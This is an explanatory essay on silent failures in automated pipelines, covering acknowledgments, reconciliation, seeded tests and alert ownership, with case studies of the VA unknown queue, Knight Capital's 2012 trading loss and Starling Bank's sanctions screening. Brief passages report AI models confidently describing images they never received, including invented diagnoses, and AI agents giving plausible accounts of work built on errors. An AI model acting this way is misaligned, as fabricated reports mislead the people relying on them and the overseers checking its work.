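# Silent failures in automated decision pipelines that use AI, and acknowledgment at each stage

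## What a silent failure is and what an acknowledgment proves

A silent failure is a failure in an automated process that produces no signal that reaches someone able and obliged to act on it. The process keeps running, and every indicator its operators watch looks normal. They learn of the failure late and usually from outside, when a customer complains or an auditor finds that two sets of records disagree. The silence period is the time between the start of the failure and when someone notices it, and harm tends to grow as this period gets longer.

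Such failures do the most damage in pipelines, which are chains of automated and human stages where each stage's output is the next stage's input. Banks use pipelines to screen payments, and hospitals use them to route doctors' orders. Many pipelines now include at least one machine-learning model, though some well-documented silent failures involve no machine learning. An acknowledgment is a message or record that shows a stage did its work. Some acknowledgments prove much more than others, and people often mistake a weak one for a strong one.

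### Four forms of silence

In the simplest case, the faulty part produces no signal. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper based on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes network switches that drop packets of data at random. The routing protocol reroutes traffic around a switch that crashes, but it doesn't detect one that loses an occasional packet, so traffic keeps flowing through the faulty switch.

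A signal can also get lost before it reaches the component that needs it. In another Azure incident, a storage server ran very low on capacity, but a bug in resource reporting hid the shortage from the storage manager, the program that decides which server receives new data. The manager kept sending data to the server, which crashed, rebooted, was counted as healthy again and received more. Eventually a failure detector took the server out of service because of the repeated reboots. This put extra load on the remaining servers, and the same thing happened to more of them.

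A failure can also be silent because the alert goes where nobody has to act on it, such as a log file that nobody reads or a mailbox that no department owns. In these cases the software sent the alert, but no specific person is responsible for responding to it.

A silent failure is most misleading when the system signals success. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogs faults in the gateway software that passes requests between applications and AI model providers. In one of them, two processes serving the same conversation each read the stored history, added a turn and wrote the whole history back, so whichever finished last erased the other's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete history. Every request returned HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, and error rates and response times stayed normal. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they were running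 a benchmark that scores how consistently a model keeps up a persona, and the scores dropped under heavy traffic. The catalog has five entries, and both engineers work for a company in the gateway market, so it shows that such faults exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

The repair depends on the form of the silent failure. If the failure produces no signal, someone has to build a detector. If the signal is lost, operators need an alarm that goes off when an expected message fails to arrive. If nobody is responsible for the signal, it needs an owner. None of these repairs helps against a false report of success, because everything the operators expected did arrive, so they need evidence from another source.

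In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) makes a related distinction. A failure is "incidental" if a known monitor would have caught it but nobody had installed that monitor. It is "structural" if no analysis of the available signals could reveal it, so operators need new information, such as human ratings of the output. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. This is not an estimate of how often failures are silent, because one independent researcher assembled the collection, and the paper's opening examples of AI failure include the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software.

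### What a model does with missing input

Conventional software often makes its failures visible even when nobody designed it to. A program that needs a number and receives an empty field will frequently crash, which shows that something went wrong. But a trained model turns almost any input of the right shape into an output of the right shape, so an output computed from missing data looks like any other.

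In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that accept both text and images describe an image they never received. They sent the models questions about pictures in 20 categories, without the pictures. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro, 200 times per image type, to diagnose a patient from a nonexistent scan, heart trace or skin photograph. The answers skewed toward disease, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. A photograph that fails to upload could therefore lead to a cancer diagnosis. All of these models now have successors, so the rates may have changed,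 although newer versions in the study sometimes did worse than older ones.

Text pipelines have the same weakness. *AI Doesn't Break Where You Think* (Pandruju, 2026), an opinion piece by a cloud architect at Amazon Web Services, describes a company assistant that looks up documents and calls other programs before it answers. If the lookup returns stale data or a call fails silently, the assistant still writes an answer, and staff blame the model for hallucinating when the fault was in the data.

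*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent failure involving numerical scores. The team built a system to detect AI-generated images, in which three detectors produce five scores between 0 (real) and 1 (AI-generated) and another model combines the scores into a verdict. At first, a detector that could not open a file returned 0.0, so the failure counted as strong evidence that the image was real. The team changed the code to return an explicit missing value, but this was not enough because they had never trained the combining model on missing scores. With four scores missing and the fifth pointing to "real", the model gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. With all five missing, it gave 99.95%.

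One team listed eleven silent defects from a single codebase. In nine of them, the failure appeared as a value within the normal range. The team presents this only as its experience with that codebase.

Retraining can prolong the effects of such a fault after it is fixed. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) gives the example of an app release with broken sound. A model that ranks posts partly by audio data performs badly while the bug lasts, and again after the fix, because engineers have meanwhile retrained it on the corrupted data.

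### Receipt, processing and outcome

A receipt acknowledgment is a message that an item arrived. A processing acknowledgment is a message that the receiver accepted and handled the item, or rejected it with a reason. Outcome confirmation is evidence, independent of the stage's own report, that the intended effect occurred. When a lender instructs a payment system to pay out a loan, a receipt acknowledgment proves only that the instruction arrived. A processing acknowledgment adds the payment system's report that it carried out the instruction. To confirm the outcome, the lender would look for the credit in the records of the borrower's bank.

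Proof that a message was delivered is not proof that the recipient acted on it. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, recall that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a short message to the sender whenever it delivered something to another computer. This helped to control congestion but was of little use to applications, because it did not show whether the other computer had acted on the message. They argued that the acknowledgment worth having can come only from the application that does the work, in the form "I did it" or "I didn't". The negative answer matters as much as the positive one, because if a stage reports only its successes, the sender cannot tell a failure from a period with little work.

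Even a full processing acknowledgment relies on the stage's own report of what it did. In an AI agent system, that report may be a plausible story built on an error, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents. Sound acknowledgments from every stage can also miss damage that happens between stages.

A timeout is a limit on how long a sender waits for an acknowledgment before it treats the silence as a problem. It doesn't show what went wrong. As Saltzer and colleagues point out, the receiver may have crashed, or its answer may only be late or lost. If the sender tries again, the receiver may repeat work it has already done and send the borrower the money twice. To prevent this, the receiving application has to recognize repeated requests, usually by a unique number on each instruction.

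A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that a process has stopped. Receiving one shows only that the part of the process that sends heartbeats is running. Reconciliation means comparing independent records, such as items in and items out, to find what is missing or duplicated. It works even if the failed stage reports nothing, but a loss can go unnoticed until the next comparison.

A dead-letter queue holds items that a system could not deliver or process. Designers add one so that a bad item doesn't block the items behind it or get lost. Somebody has to know that the queue exists and empty it.

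### The unknown queue

On October 24, 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital to use a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The system failed at matching orders to locations, a step that involved no machine learning. Clinicians picked a location for each order from a menu, which included locations that the software had not matched to that type of order. If a clinician picked one of those, the system accepted the signed order and showed it as successfully placed, but sent it to a holding area called the "unknown queue" instead of to the clinic that should have treated the patient.

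The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) reports that by June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. VA reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one major case, a clinician ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled it, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand.

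The Inspector General did not independently verify these figures. VA's Deputy Secretary disputed parts of the account, arguing that the radiology entries were not unfilled orders and that orders went unfilled mainly because of human error. The inspectors rejected both points. According to a document Cerner produced, a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader denied to the inspectors having known about the queue before the launch.

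Patients raised the first alarm when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician filed a trouble ticket, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. Hospital staff could not list the queue's contents themselves until March 2022, so a Cerner employee sent them a daily report, and they canceled and re-entered each order by hand. Cerner removed unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added an alert for clinicians in February 2022. On June 23, 2022, a VA executive told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

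The clinicians got a false signal of success. The queue recorded each failure, but nobody at the hospital could see it. Comparing signed orders with the orders each clinic received would probably have exposed the gap within days. VA's older record system had a simpler safeguard, which alerted the clinician to an invalid order and blocked the signature. This is a hard block, which stops an action until the user meets a stated condition, unlike a soft warning, which the user can dismiss.

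### Gray failure

The patients in Spokane noticed a fault that the hospital's software did not register. Huang and colleagues define gray failure by this kind of mismatch, which they call differential observability. A system suffers a gray failure when at least one of its users, either a person or another program, detects a problem that the system's own observer, the component that monitors for faults, does not. This is dangerous because repair depends on the observer, so no repair starts while only the users can detect the problem.

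Gray failures occur easily when a monitor relies on heartbeats. If the part of a program that handles requests freezes while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running, clients get no service and the monitor shows no fault. In Azure, some virtual machines lost their network connections, but their heartbeats kept arriving because they took a different route through the host computer. Recovery didn't begin until a customer reported the problem.

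Redundancy can make matters worse. Suppose a request needs answers from *m* servers, and each answer passes through one of *n* core switches at random. The chance that the request crosses one particular faulty switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. For example, with 20 switches and 100 servers, the chance is 99.4%, so a single gray switch slows nearly every request. Each additional switch could also develop a gray failure.

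Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what users experience, for instance by sending test traffic between servers. They concede that no system can measure everything its users observe, and that heavy probing can add load to a machine that already has problems.

Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. *MeshHeal* (2026) defines an agent in gray failure as one that stays available and returns responses with valid syntax but has become less able to solve some tasks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) treats "fail-plausible" behavior as an escalation of gray failure, in which the observer receives a counterfeit signal where an older system would have sent none.

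### A loan pipeline in numbers

Small silent errors add up across stages. In an invented example, a lender puts 10,000 applications through ten stages: intake, document reading, identity check, income data, credit history, fraud screening, preparation of the model's inputs, scoring by the model, the decision rule and the letter to the applicant. Each stage silently spoils 0.5% of the cases it handles, independently of the others. The probability that an application gets through unspoiled is 0.995^10, or about 0.951, so about 489 applications end up wrong, although each stage on its own is 99.5% accurate.

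If each stage now has a check that catches 90% of its errors and stops those cases until someone repairs them, the rate of undetected errors falls to 0.05% per stage, and about 50 cases end up wrong (10,000 × (1 − 0.9995^10)). Staff then have to work through about 450 stopped cases, plus any false alarms.

Both results assume that errors at different stages are independent and that the checks miss errors at random. Under these assumptions, the number of wrong cases varies little between batches. Without checks, about 19 batches in 20 would contain between 450 and 530 wrong cases, a range that a manager could plan for.

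A shared cause of error breaks the assumption that stages fail independently. Suppose all ten stages read from one customer database, and a bad update corrupts it on one day in 200. Each stage still has a long-run error rate of 0.5%, but no application goes wrong on 199 of those days and all 10,000 go wrong on the other. The checks may fail that day too. If they compare each stage's output with the same corrupted database, they find no errors, and the catch rate falls from 90% to zero.

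Real errors often have shared causes. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) notes that errors in real tabular data are rarely independent and that missing values are mostly systematic. In Singh and colleagues' image detector, three of the five scores came from versions of one model that shared a preprocessing step, so when that step failed on an image, all three scores were lost. They now propose that the system give a verdict only when at least two different model designs have produced a score.

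When the lender counts its decisions at the end of the day, it finds 6,100 approved, 2,700 declined and 1,050 referred to a human underwriter. These add up to 9,850, so 150 of the 10,000 applications are missing. This count is the simplest form of reconciliation. It requires only a few totals and no knowledge of lending, and it reveals a loss whatever the cause, unless duplicates have filled the gap. Matching application numbers would detect those duplicates.

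Counting decisions does not check the data behind them. Suppose the income data for 300 applicants came back empty and the software stored each blank as zero. The model scored them as people with no income, and the decision rule declined most of them. All 300 received a decision, so they are counted as complete.

To find them, the lender needs a check on content. It could use an invariant, a property that holds for every input when the system works correctly. For example, the rule could be that an application reaches the model only if its income field matches the figure on the applicant's form, and that an application with no income figure goes to a person. The lender could also run a seeded test, which sends a known input through the live system to check that it produces the correct response. It could submit a fictitious application with no income figure and check that the system refers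 it to a person. Singh and colleagues adopted a small test of this kind after a fault in one type of processor turned three of their scores into non-numbers. At startup, their software feeds the model a fixed dummy input and moves the model to another processor if the result is not a proper number.

The income check cannot detect the 150 missing applications because they dropped out while the software was reading their documents, before the check could run.

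## Knight Capital, 2012: fills that were not reported back and warnings nobody owned

Comparing what enters a stage with what leaves it can reveal extra items as well as missing ones. On August 1, 2012, an order router at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. The router, a program that sends orders to stock exchanges, used no AI.

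The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight neither admitted nor denied them. The order covers the firm's compliance with SEC rules, so it has a lot of detail about missing controls and little about why staff acted as they did.

### How old code came back into use

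Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. Once the venues had filled all ten, the router had to stop sending child orders.

An old function in the router, called Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled Power Peg's count, so the function could still send child orders but would no longer stop when the parent was complete. This did no harm as long as no order activated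 the code.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was preparing to start a program for small investors' orders on August 1. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg function, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" activated the new function on servers that had the new code, but it activated Power Peg on any server that didn't.

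Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Over the 45 minutes, it made about 19,000 trades per customer order.

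The exchanges reported these trades back to Knight, and one part of Knight's order system recorded that the customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The missing acknowledgment was therefore between two parts of Knight's own software, not between firms. An AI agent that places an order and never receives the result may similarly place the order again.

Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, the exchange reviewed 140 securities and canceled trades in only six, so Knight bore most of the cost. The first estimate of the loss, $440 million, exceeded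 the firm's second-quarter revenue, which The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) put at $289 million. Within a week, outside investors paid $400 million for a majority stake in the company.

### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a warning before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders for trading before the official open triggered them, not the 212 orders that caused the loss. The system had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30.

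Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterward. The emails went to a group, and no particular person in it had to read them, answer them or pass them on.

### Noticing the problem without stopping it

People noticed the faulty trades almost immediately. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reports that the NYSE contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open and that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. Total trading on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It reached its peak, about six times the average, at 9:58. Most of the excess trading therefore happened after the exchange had contacted Knight.

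Senior staff at Knight could also see the problem on their own screens. The firm had a holding account, the 33 Account, for several kinds of positions, including trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order. Knight was already doing a form of reconciliation, and the unmatched trades were piling up in this account.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on its 33 Account, but exceeding it did not stop the router. At the average pace of that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Staff had to watch the firm's main risk monitor, PMON, because it sent no automatic alerts, and they had to know the limits because it did not display them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

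Knight had no procedures to guide its supervisors or technicians in handling such an incident. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the team went through eight sets of software before finding it. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made things worse because the older code on those servers also contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. Rolling back to the last working version is a normal response to a bad software release, but that version had worked only because orders did not yet carry the flag.

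Other traders were puzzled that nobody switched the system off. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) gives one possible reason. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell for others. Market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error, while other high-speed traders can stop whenever they like. A technician at Knight would have had to decide within minutes whether this error was big enough to justify stopping.

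A firm can be criticized either for halting a malfunctioning system or for leaving it running. In 2015 the NYSE found a fault in its own systems and halted trading for several hours, and a newspaper column said that it had stopped for an ordinary glitch. Allspaw (2019) contrasts this with the Knight case, in which critics attacked the firm for not stopping. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

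### Would a fill acknowledgment have prevented the loss?

Knight would have avoided nearly all of the loss if the part of its system that recorded completed orders had reported them to the router, and the router had acted on the reports. Sending the reports to Power Peg alone would have changed nothing, because that code no longer had a working count. The router would have needed to check every child order, whichever function created it, and block any whose parent order was complete. The eighth server would then have sent some excess orders before stopping, while the first confirmations were on their way back.

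Soon after the event, the former bank technologist George Michaels guessed in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the program had failed to register its fills and had kept trading after it should have stopped.

This remedy depends on the faulty component. If the check is part of the router's own software, a technician who misses a server may also leave it without the check.

### Would comparing orders in and out have prevented it?

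One control Knight lacked, according to the SEC, was a comparison of orders entering and leaving the router. This comparison has to count shares rather than orders, because the router normally sends several child orders for each parent order. The shares already traded for a customer, plus those in child orders still waiting at an exchange, must never exceed the number the customer asked for.

A separate program that tested this before each child order left the firm, and blocked any order that failed, would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Nobody would have needed to know about Power Peg, the flag or the missed server to write it. The program would work just as well if the router contained a trained model whose decisions nobody could fully explain.

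Making the same comparison after the orders had left would only have shortened the incident. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, though this figure is rough because the final loss depended on the prices Knight could get for the shares. If a check had run every minute and stopped the router automatically, Knight would probably have lost less than that, since trading started slowly. A check that only displayed a number on a screen might have saved very little, because staff could already see a large unexplained position in the 33 Account at the open, and the router still kept running for most of an hour.

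A block before each order also delays every order in a business that competes on speed, and it can stop legitimate orders if its own records are wrong. A reader who signed as JC, commenting on Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), points out that a router must track remaining shares, cancellations sent and cancellations rejected, over connections that can drop and replay old messages. JC concludes that good software practice is not enough and that a firm must also have an independent gateway that can limit the damage.

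### Would an alert with an owner and a deadline have prevented it?

The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, early enough to prevent the whole loss. Whether the emails would have prevented it depends on what the owner of the alert had to do.

An alert has an owner when one named person on duty must respond to it. Escalation means sending the alert to someone else, usually with more authority, if the owner does not respond within a set time. At Knight, software could have grouped the 97 identical errors into one alert and sent it at 8:01 to the engineer responsible for the router, then to a manager if the engineer had not confirmed it by 8:10.

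This alone might not have been enough. Even if the owner had confirmed the alert on time, they might not have found the cause by 9:30, because the message referred to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. The owner might also have tried the obvious repair of removing the new code. If orders still carried the flag, all eight servers would then have run Power Peg at the open, and the loss could have been larger.

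The deadline therefore needs a default action. For example, if nobody has explained the error by 9:15, the router stays disconnected when the market opens. With that rule, the alert would have prevented the loss even if nobody had understood it, whereas an alert with an owner but no default action only gives people a chance to prevent the loss. An alert that first reached its owner after the market opened could only have shortened the incident.

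A default stop will sometimes turn out to be unnecessary. Knight's second-quarter revenue averaged about $4.6 million per trading day, so the August loss equaled about 100 days of revenue. On these figures, closing the entire firm for a day would be worthwhile if more than one such closure in 100 prevented a loss of this size. This does not count customers who would leave after repeated closures. But Knight would have had to disconnect only the router, which handled roughly a tenth of the firm's trading.

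### Do the emails matter only in hindsight?

In his Kitchen Soap post, the engineer John Allspaw objects to using the SEC's order to explain the accident. The order lists things that Knight's people did not do, and he argues that this cannot explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He asks whether Knight's system had sent such emails before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether the order's paragraph about them would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000. He writes that almost any outage turns out to have had warning signs that people missed.

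He is right that the emails are weak evidence against the people who received them. The SEC does not report how many messages of this type arrived on a normal day. If there were hundreds, another 97 would not have stood out, and ignoring them would have been a reasonable habit. The wording might have stood out more, because it referred to a function no longer in use, but that depends on whether "Power Peg disabled" had appeared before, which the SEC's order does not state either.

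The objection has less force against the controls themselves. A firm can require an owner for every automated error message without knowing which message will matter. If each message takes three minutes to check, 97 of them take almost five hours, so it makes sense to group identical ones and switch off those that nobody needs. Comparing shares in with shares out depends even less on hindsight, because nobody has to foresee a particular fault to know that a router should not trade more than the customer ordered.

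Hindsight also affects which remedy people choose. In experiments by Morris, Moore and Sim, reported in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, participants thought about how an accident might have been avoided. Many who came up with an "if only" thought then chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. At Knight, the obvious thought is "if only the technician had copied the code to the eighth server", which suggests having a second person check each installation. The SEC says this check could have averted the events of August 1. It probably would have, but it would not protect the firm from a router that malfunctions for some other reason.

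JC replies to Allspaw that nobody needed hindsight, because the SEC had required controls at the point of market access nearly two years before the accident. Allspaw answers that the rule is far from exact, since it requires "appropriate" thresholds and ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what is appropriate. Each is right about part of the rule, which requires firms to have a control that rejects orders but doesn't specify the thresholds.

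### The market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or that give their customers such access. Most had to comply from July 2011, though they had a few more months to meet some requirements.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires each firm to have a documented system of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The controls must reject orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed sensible limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The firm must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

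Knight had no hard block between the router and the market that could reject an order. It checked incoming customer orders at earlier stages, but those orders were valid, and the error arose later, inside the router. The SEC therefore found that Knight had no adequate control against erroneous orders at the last point before the market. It also found that the firm had no overall capital limit that could stop orders automatically. PMON could not meet either requirement because it showed positions only after the trades.

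The rule does not mention acknowledging fills inside a firm or making someone responsible for alerts. The SEC relied on the general duty to have reasonably designed controls. It faulted Knight for not monitoring the emails, lacking adequate checks on new code and giving staff no guidance on incidents.

Knight had assessed itself before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. That review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes. Knight corrected that problem but did not ask whether another system could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when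 he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a breach.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The accident also led to proposals for a "kill switch" outside the firm, which an industry group that included exchanges and brokers supported. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* describes a version in which an exchange would halt a broker whose trading volume passed a preset threshold. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, disliked the idea because it could stop all of a firm's trading when only one part was at fault, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. The article says a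 switch might have saved Knight a lot of money.

At an SEC meeting in October 2012, SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" kill switch would be better than one with adjustable limits. According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, the panelists wanted several layers of thresholds and time for the firm to explain itself before the switch halted its trading. Knight had that chance on August 1, when the exchange warned it within minutes of the open, but its router kept trading for more than half an hour.

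## Starling Bank, 2017 to 2023: a sanctions check that raised no alerts

From July 2017 to January 2023, software at Starling Bank, a British bank that customers use through a phone app, checked individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK's sanctions list. In the last seven months of that period, it raised no sanctions alerts about these customers, a sign that something was wrong.

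The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises British banks' controls against financial crime. The main account of the case is the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which followed a settlement with Starling. The notice describes an automated matching system and does not mention machine learning.

### How the check shrank to 39 names

Sanctions can freeze a person's money, and breaching them is a crime in the UK. The Treasury publishes the names of sanctioned people in its Consolidated List, and banks use software to check their customers against it. When a customer's details resemble those of a listed person, the software raises an alert, and an employee decides whether they are the same person.

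Starling began this screening in 2017. From July 20 of that year, a configuration error limited the comparison to listed people with UK citizenship or residence, which left out almost 99% of the list. Meanwhile, Starling grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million.

The FCA noticed part of the problem first. In March 2021 it told Starling that the bank was screening customers only against sanctions records for people with known links to the UK, although its written policy required much wider checks. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk that a sanctioned person might move to Britain without the authorities' knowledge and open an account. The notice calls the restriction a misconfiguration and does not explain how it relates to the practice that the FCA criticized in 2021. Perhaps staff knew that the screening left out people with no link to the UK, which may sound reasonable,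 but didn't know that only 39 names remained.

In February 2022, as the UK changed its sanctions on Russia, the FCA reminded thousands of firms, including Starling, to screen against the latest list and test their systems. In January 2023 Starling's "second line", the compliance and risk staff who check the work of the business teams, began a full review of sanctions screening. On January 30 the reviewers found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers since July 1, 2022, and they traced this to the misconfiguration.

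Starling corrected and tested the configuration by February 10, then rescreened all 3.5 million active customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. If each took ten minutes, examining them all would have taken 8,000 hours. Starling found that at least one person under sanctions had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

The second line also found why the error had lasted so long. Starling had no method for testing its screening, at launch or later, and no record that anyone had tested it. Nobody compiled alert numbers. The software compared customers with the list only once every 14 days, a setting left over from when the bank was small. In 2021 an outside consultancy had warned that the second line was not checking the sanctions controls often enough.

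Starling also left some international payments unscreened, and it checked the rest with a tool meant for screening customers. A review of almost 4 million past payments lasted until September 2024 and produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. The review found potential sanctions breaches, which Starling reported to the authorities.

Starling now screens customers daily and has a new system for screening payments. It also agreed to test its configurations regularly, track the number of alerts and control which version of each list the software uses. Outside testers judged the customer screening effective in November 2023 and the payment screening effective in March 2024.

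### What the fine covered

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for the sanctions failures and for breaching a formal requirement. In September 2021 the bank had agreed not to open new accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls, but it then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 such customers.

These breaches were also silent at first. A control meant to keep out people whose accounts Starling had closed over financial crime concerns had not updated correctly. By the time the bank noticed in July 2022, 294 of these people had opened new accounts. Starling had no formal program to monitor whether it was meeting the requirement. Senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for it, and the engineers who had to change the software had not been told about it.

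Of the total fine, £959,426 is Starling's income from the forbidden customers, plus interest. The other £28 million covers both breaches, and the FCA does not divide it between them. The FCA's usual formula, in this case 15% of four years' revenue, would have given about £168 million. The FCA judged that disproportionate, reduced it to £40 million, then took off 30% for early settlement. Therese Chambers, a joint head of enforcement at the FCA, called the sanctions controls "shockingly lax".

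### Two meanings of zero

A sanctions check may raise no alerts because the bank has no sanctioned customers or because the check isn't working. Starling had rated its sanctions risk as low, so anyone who noticed the lack of alerts had a ready explanation for it.

An absence of alerts is a clearer sign of a fault than an absence of sanctioned customers, because most alerts are false. Few sanctioned people are likely to open an account at a British app-based bank, but many other customers have names similar to theirs. Starling's rescreening produced about one alert for every 73 customers, so a working system at a bank of this size should produce false alerts steadily. These alerts can show that the check is running, but only if someone counts them and knows what they are. Starling's only written procedure for handling them did not explain what a screening alert was.

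A processing acknowledgment for each customer would not have exposed the fault. The system could have truthfully reported "checked, no match" for millions of people, because it had checked them against 39 names. A better acknowledgment would have included the number of names compared, since anyone who knew the rough length of the list would have seen that 39 was wrong. But software may count the names it loads rather than the names it compares, and Starling's error affected the matching. The surest way to test the matching is to submit a name that should match.

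### Sending a listed name through the system

Starling could have run a seeded test by creating a fictitious customer with the details of one person picked at random from the list, then waiting for an alert. The system did not check customers against 3,049 of the 3,088 people on the list, so there was about a 98.7% chance that no alert would come, which would have exposed the fault. Because screening ran every 14 days, the result might have taken two weeks. Testing a second random name would have reduced the chance of missing the fault from about 1 in 79 to about 1 in 6,400.

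The tester has to choose the name at random. A tester in London who picked a familiar name might have chosen someone living in Britain, received an alert and concluded that the system worked.

Starling's fault was easy to find this way because it affected nearly the whole list. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of the names, a test with *n* random names finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 1%, a test with one name will almost certainly miss the fault, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 300 names. It may then be simpler to submit every name on the list and check that each one raises an alert.

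Exact copies of the listed names test only the easiest matches. A customer may spell a name differently from the Treasury, especially if the original is in Arabic or Russian script, so testers should include altered spellings. They have to decide in advance how different a spelling can be and still require a match. Altered spellings matter even more when a trained model does the matching, because it may miss a group of names that no written rule excludes. Testers can check the model without understanding it, as long as they know the right answer for each test.

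The main difficulty is keeping test records separate from real ones. Staff must not report a fictitious customer to the authorities, for example. But if the software treats test records differently, the test no longer shows what happens to real customers. Testing a separate copy of the system has a similar weakness, because the copy may be configured correctly when the live system is not. Someone also has to confirm from time to time that the test still works, since a check can run every day without testing anything.

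### How long a working system can stay silent

Between seeded tests, a bank can use an alarm that goes off when alerts stop arriving. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate λ, the probability that a working system raises none during a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). This follows from dividing *t* into *n* short intervals, each with a probability λ*t*/*n* of containing an alert. The probability that all of them are empty is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−λ*t*) as the intervals get shorter.

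Suppose a bank normally gets two alerts a week. The probability of a week without alerts is e^(−2), or 13.5%, so one such week is weak evidence of a failure. The probability is 1.8% for two weeks and 0.25% for three. The bank could set an alarm to go off when the probability falls to 1 in 1,000, after about 24 days without alerts, or seven times the average gap between them. With about 100 gaps a year, it would get a false alarm roughly once every ten years.

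At this rate, an alarm counting from July 1, 2022, would have gone off on July 25, six months before Starling's reviewers noticed the lack of alerts. Even if a working system raised only one alert a month, the probability of seven months without any would be e^(−7), or about 1 in 1,100.

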